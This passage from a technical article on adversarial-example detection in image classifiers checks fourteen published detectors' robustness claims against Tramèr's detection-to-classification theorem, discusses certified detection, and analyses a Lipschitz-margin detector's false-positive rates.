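Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. He converted each paper's error rates into robust accuracy with detection at the paper's budget $\epsilon$, then compared it with the most robust classifier he could find at $\epsilon/2$. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a more robust classifier than any he knew of, though none of the papers claimed such an advance. The names in the table are those of the papers' authors, usually the first, and the claimed figures are lower bounds.

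| Detector | Data | Budget $\epsilon$ | Claimed at $\epsilon$, with detection | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | 0.5, $L_\infty$ | 98% | 94% |
| LID (Ma) | MNIST | 4.2, $L_2$ | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | 8.9, $L_2$ | 74% | 0% |
| GAT (Yin) | CIFAR-10 | 1.7, $L_2$ | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | 2.7, $L_2$ | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | 2.9, $L_2$ | 75% | 30% |
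| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | 4.0, $L_2$ | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | 4/255, $L_\infty$ | 96% | 85% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, $L_\infty$ | 66% | 79% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | 20/255, $L_\infty$ | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | 26/255, $L_\infty$ | 80% | 44% |
| Xu | ImageNet | 1.0, $L_2$ | 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | 2/255, $L_\infty$ | 68% | 55% |
| Jha | ImageNet | 2/255, $L_\infty$ | 30% | 55% |
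| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255, $L_\infty$ | 76% | 30% |
| Hu (listed under Yu) | ImageNet | 26/255, $L_\infty$ | 7% | 5% |

The generative classifiers of Li and colleagues were claimed to have a robust accuracy with detection of at least 80% at 26/255. If so, searching around each rejected input would give a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 80% at 13/255, nearly double the 44% of the best classifier at that budget. The later attack on the generative classifiers succeeded on every image at 8/255, less than a third of the claimed budget.

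GAT's results imply a classifier with at least 90% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 0.85. The best known classifier has 66%. GAT's results, which are for a budget of 1.7, look doubtful even without the theorem. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 7.8 levels gives an $L_2$ distance just under 1.7, so a system with 90% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 1.7 would have at least 90% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 7.8/255. In tests by Yin and colleagues, GAT's generative system had only 55% at 8/255.

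Most of these papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues did run an adaptive attack, but their claim is among the least plausible in the table. Their CIFAR-10 results imply 56% robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 2, where the best classifier had 10%. Tramèr concludes that a stronger attack would probably break the detector.

Passing the check is not evidence that a detector works. Roth's detector passed because the 66% claimed for it was below the 79% that classifiers had already reached, but an adaptive attack later got every altered image past it.

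### Comparing the claims with current classifiers

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so a claim that looked incredible then may no longer look so. RobustBench and Tramèr's table use different budgets, but a model's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so its accuracy at a smaller budget, or on natural images, is an upper limit on its accuracy at a larger one. The figures Bunzel reports are enough to settle the comparison for five claims.

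| Claim | Implied classifier | Best classifier on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Li, CIFAR-10 | 80% at 13/255 | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| Lee, CIFAR-10 | 81% at 10/255 | 75.3% at 8/255 |
| GAT, CIFAR-10 | 90% at 0.85, $L_2$ | 87.3% at 0.5, $L_2$ |
| Ma and Liu, CIFAR-10 | 96% at 2/255 | 95.7% on natural images |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | 76% at 5/255 | 62.1% at 4/255 |

All five claims still imply a better classifier than any on the list. The gaps for GAT and for Ma and Liu look small only because the comparison favours the claims. GAT's 90% is compared with a result at a much smaller budget, and Ma and Liu's 96% is compared with accuracy under no attack.

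Ma and Liu's ImageNet claim, by contrast, is probably no longer remarkable. It implies a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at 1/255, when the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 55%. The most robust ImageNet model on RobustBench now labels 78.8% of natural images correctly and 62.1% under attack at 4/255. Its accuracy at 1/255 is probably above 68%, since it loses only about 17 points by 4/255 and would have to lose about 11 of them in the first quarter of that budget to fall lower. The detector still fails the check because of its CIFAR-10 claim.

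These figures don't settle the other claims. Two of them beat the best classifier only narrowly in 2022, Feinman's by 43% to 36% and Hu's by 7% to 5%, so newer classifiers may now match them. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and RobustBench may not list the best models.

### Limits of the argument

The theorem doesn't prove that any of these claims is false, because nobody could run the classifier it constructs. With a detector for a budget of 8/255, the classifier would have to search every image within four levels of the input. Each of the 3,072 colour values could be at any of up to nine levels, so there would be up to about $10^{2931}$ images to search. A classifier with that much computing power might be far more robust than any existing one, so the detector's claim could still be true.

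Tramèr says he doesn't know whether this is possible but gives two reasons to doubt it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in an artificial task with Gaussian data, a more robust classifier needs more training data, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new images rather than fitting the training images. Both constructions use the same training data as the system they start from, so they can't make up for a shortage of data.

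This evidence is good but indirect. The CIFAR-10 result concerns computation during training, whereas Tramèr's classifier does its extra computation when it labels an input. Tramèr argues that this difference makes his classifier weaker than one trained with unlimited computing power, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

A gradient search could replace the exhaustive one as a practical test. It would start from an image altered by up to $\epsilon/2$ that the system rejects, and look within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that the system accepts. If the system mislabels that input, it is an undetected adversarial input within the original budget, so the robustness claimed for the detector does not hold for that image. If the search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might succeed.

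The proof also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, a small area in which an attacker can change pixels freely, does not obey it. An attacker can put one small patch in the top left corner of a picture and another in the bottom right, and no small patch covers both. The same reasoning still shows that a detector able to withstand two patches yields a classifier able to withstand one, but this weaker result does not apply to a detector built to withstand a single patch.

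For text, the number of replaced words is a true distance, so the theorem applies to attacks that limit this number. It doesn't apply to rewriting that only has to preserve the meaning, because small changes in meaning can add up. For example, "fair" can mean "just", and "just" can mean "only", but "fair" doesn't mean "only".

Finally, robust accuracy counts every harmful input that exists, whether or not an attacker could find it. The theorem doesn't rule out a useful detector if the only inputs it misses are too hard to find in practice, or if attackers don't know about the detector. A paper that reports catching 95% of the images from one static attack may be correct. The theorem gives a reason for doubt only when someone treats that number as robustness against every attack.

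### Certified detection

The guarantee from a certified defence does not depend on the strength of the attacks used to test it. A certified classifier comes with a method for proving that no alteration of a particular input within the budget changes its label. Certified detection extends this to systems that may reject inputs, where the proof must show that every alteration within the budget gets either the correct label or a rejection.

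The known results fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported a classifier with 39% certified robust accuracy at 4/255. By the converse, this implies a slow detector with the same accuracy at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) built a fast detector with 37% at that budget. At twice those budgets, the certified figures were 33% for classification at 8/255 and 32% for detection at 16/255.

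Tramèr takes this as support for his view that, with current techniques, rejection lets a system cover about twice the budget and little more. He also cautions that the theorem is a weaker plausibility check here, because a defender with unlimited computing power could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the budget. A surprisingly good certified detector would therefore not imply a surprising classifier.

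### A detector based on margins

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) certify detection differently, using the classifier's margin and Lipschitz constant. The margin $q(x)$ is the largest logit minus the second largest. Moving the input by an $L_2$ distance $r$ moves the logit vector by at most $Lr$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant.

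To change a label from "cat" to "dog", an attacker has to use up the lead that "cat" has over "dog" and then build a lead for "dog". The difference between two logits can change by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ times the size of the perturbation, so

$$q(\hat x) + q(x) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\hat x - x\|_2.$$

The defender doesn't know $q(x)$, the margin of the original image, but it can't be negative, so every adversarial input within the budget has a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. A detector that flags all inputs with margins up to that size catches every such adversarial input, whatever the attack.

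The full guarantee needs a known value of $L$, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested it on SortNet, a network designed to have $L = 1$. Even at small $L_2$ budgets, the detector flagged many natural CIFAR-10 images: 10.5% at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. The Carlini-Wagner attack on MagNet changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of 0.45, and a guarantee covering a change of that size would require rejecting about half of all natural images. At a budget of 0.5, the best classifier on RobustBench labels 87.3% of images correctly under attack and rejects none, although its robustness is not proven.

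Even these false-positive rates need checking. SortNet can certify that a label won't change within a radius of $q(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$, and flagging every input whose radius is below $\epsilon$ is equivalent to the paper's detector. Yet the paper reports that this rule flags 86% of natural images at a budget of 0.5, compared with 58.5% for its own detector, and doesn't explain the difference. Its discussion also gives the fully certified detector a rate of 35% to 41% at that budget, but in the results those figures are for two approximate versions.

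The threshold is higher than robust accuracy with detection requires. That measure counts a flagged natural image as a failure, so the guarantee only has to cover natural images the detector accepts. If an accepted image and its altered copy both had margins above $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon/2$, the sum of those margins would violate the inequality, so half the threshold is enough. The detector could then cover a budget of 1.0 with the threshold it now uses for 0.5, and would flag 58.5% of natural images instead of 95%.

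#### Ordinary networks

For an ordinary network, nobody has a useful value of $L$. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore estimate it for each input $z$ by running a ten-step attack of their own within the budget, which gives an altered input $z'$. The simpler of their two approximate detectors flags $z$ if

$$q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\epsilon, \qquad L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}.$$

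Here $q(z')$ is the lead that the original label of $z$ still has at $z'$, and it is negative if the attack changed the label. Substituting $L'$ into the first formula cancels the estimate and leaves $q(z') \le 0$, so the detector flags an input when the defender's own attack can change its label.

This is close to Tramèr's converse, except that it uses a gradient search and a radius of $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon/2$. The detection rates are excellent because an adversarial input always has a differently labelled input within $\epsilon$, namely the original image. The false alarms occur because the detector flags every natural image on which the ten-step attack succeeds. With VGG16, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector caught every image from the main test attack but flagged 15% of natural images at an $L_2$ budget of 0.05, 29.5% at 0.1 and 93% at 0.5. The other approximate detector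 did about as badly, and its $L_\infty$ version flagged 90.5% of natural images at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

The most favourable result came from ImageNet. With a vision transformer, the second detector caught every adversarial image at an $L_2$ budget of 0.1 and flagged only 3.6% of natural ones. But in an ordinary image file, that budget lets an attacker change at most 650 of about 150,000 colour values by one level each.

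The proof for the approximate detectors applies only to inputs where the estimate $L'$ is large enough, and checking that requires the original image. A deployed system therefore can't check which of its decisions the proof covers. In the VGG16 test at 0.1, the proof covered 76% of adversarial images from the standard attack but only 9% from an adaptive one. A more thorough estimate raised coverage for the adaptive attack to 98%.

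The detector still caught all the adaptive images on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet at most 2.8% of attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. However, the adaptive attack only maximised the margin of the wrong label. It wasn't directly optimised to make the defender's ten-step search fail, although the detector depends on that search.

Adversarially training the classifier reduced false alarms the most. It cut the simpler detector's false-positive rate at 0.5 from 93% to 30%, while the detector still caught 98% of adversarial images. This is expected from Tramèr's result, because the detector accepts a natural image only if the classifier's label already withstands the defender's attack.
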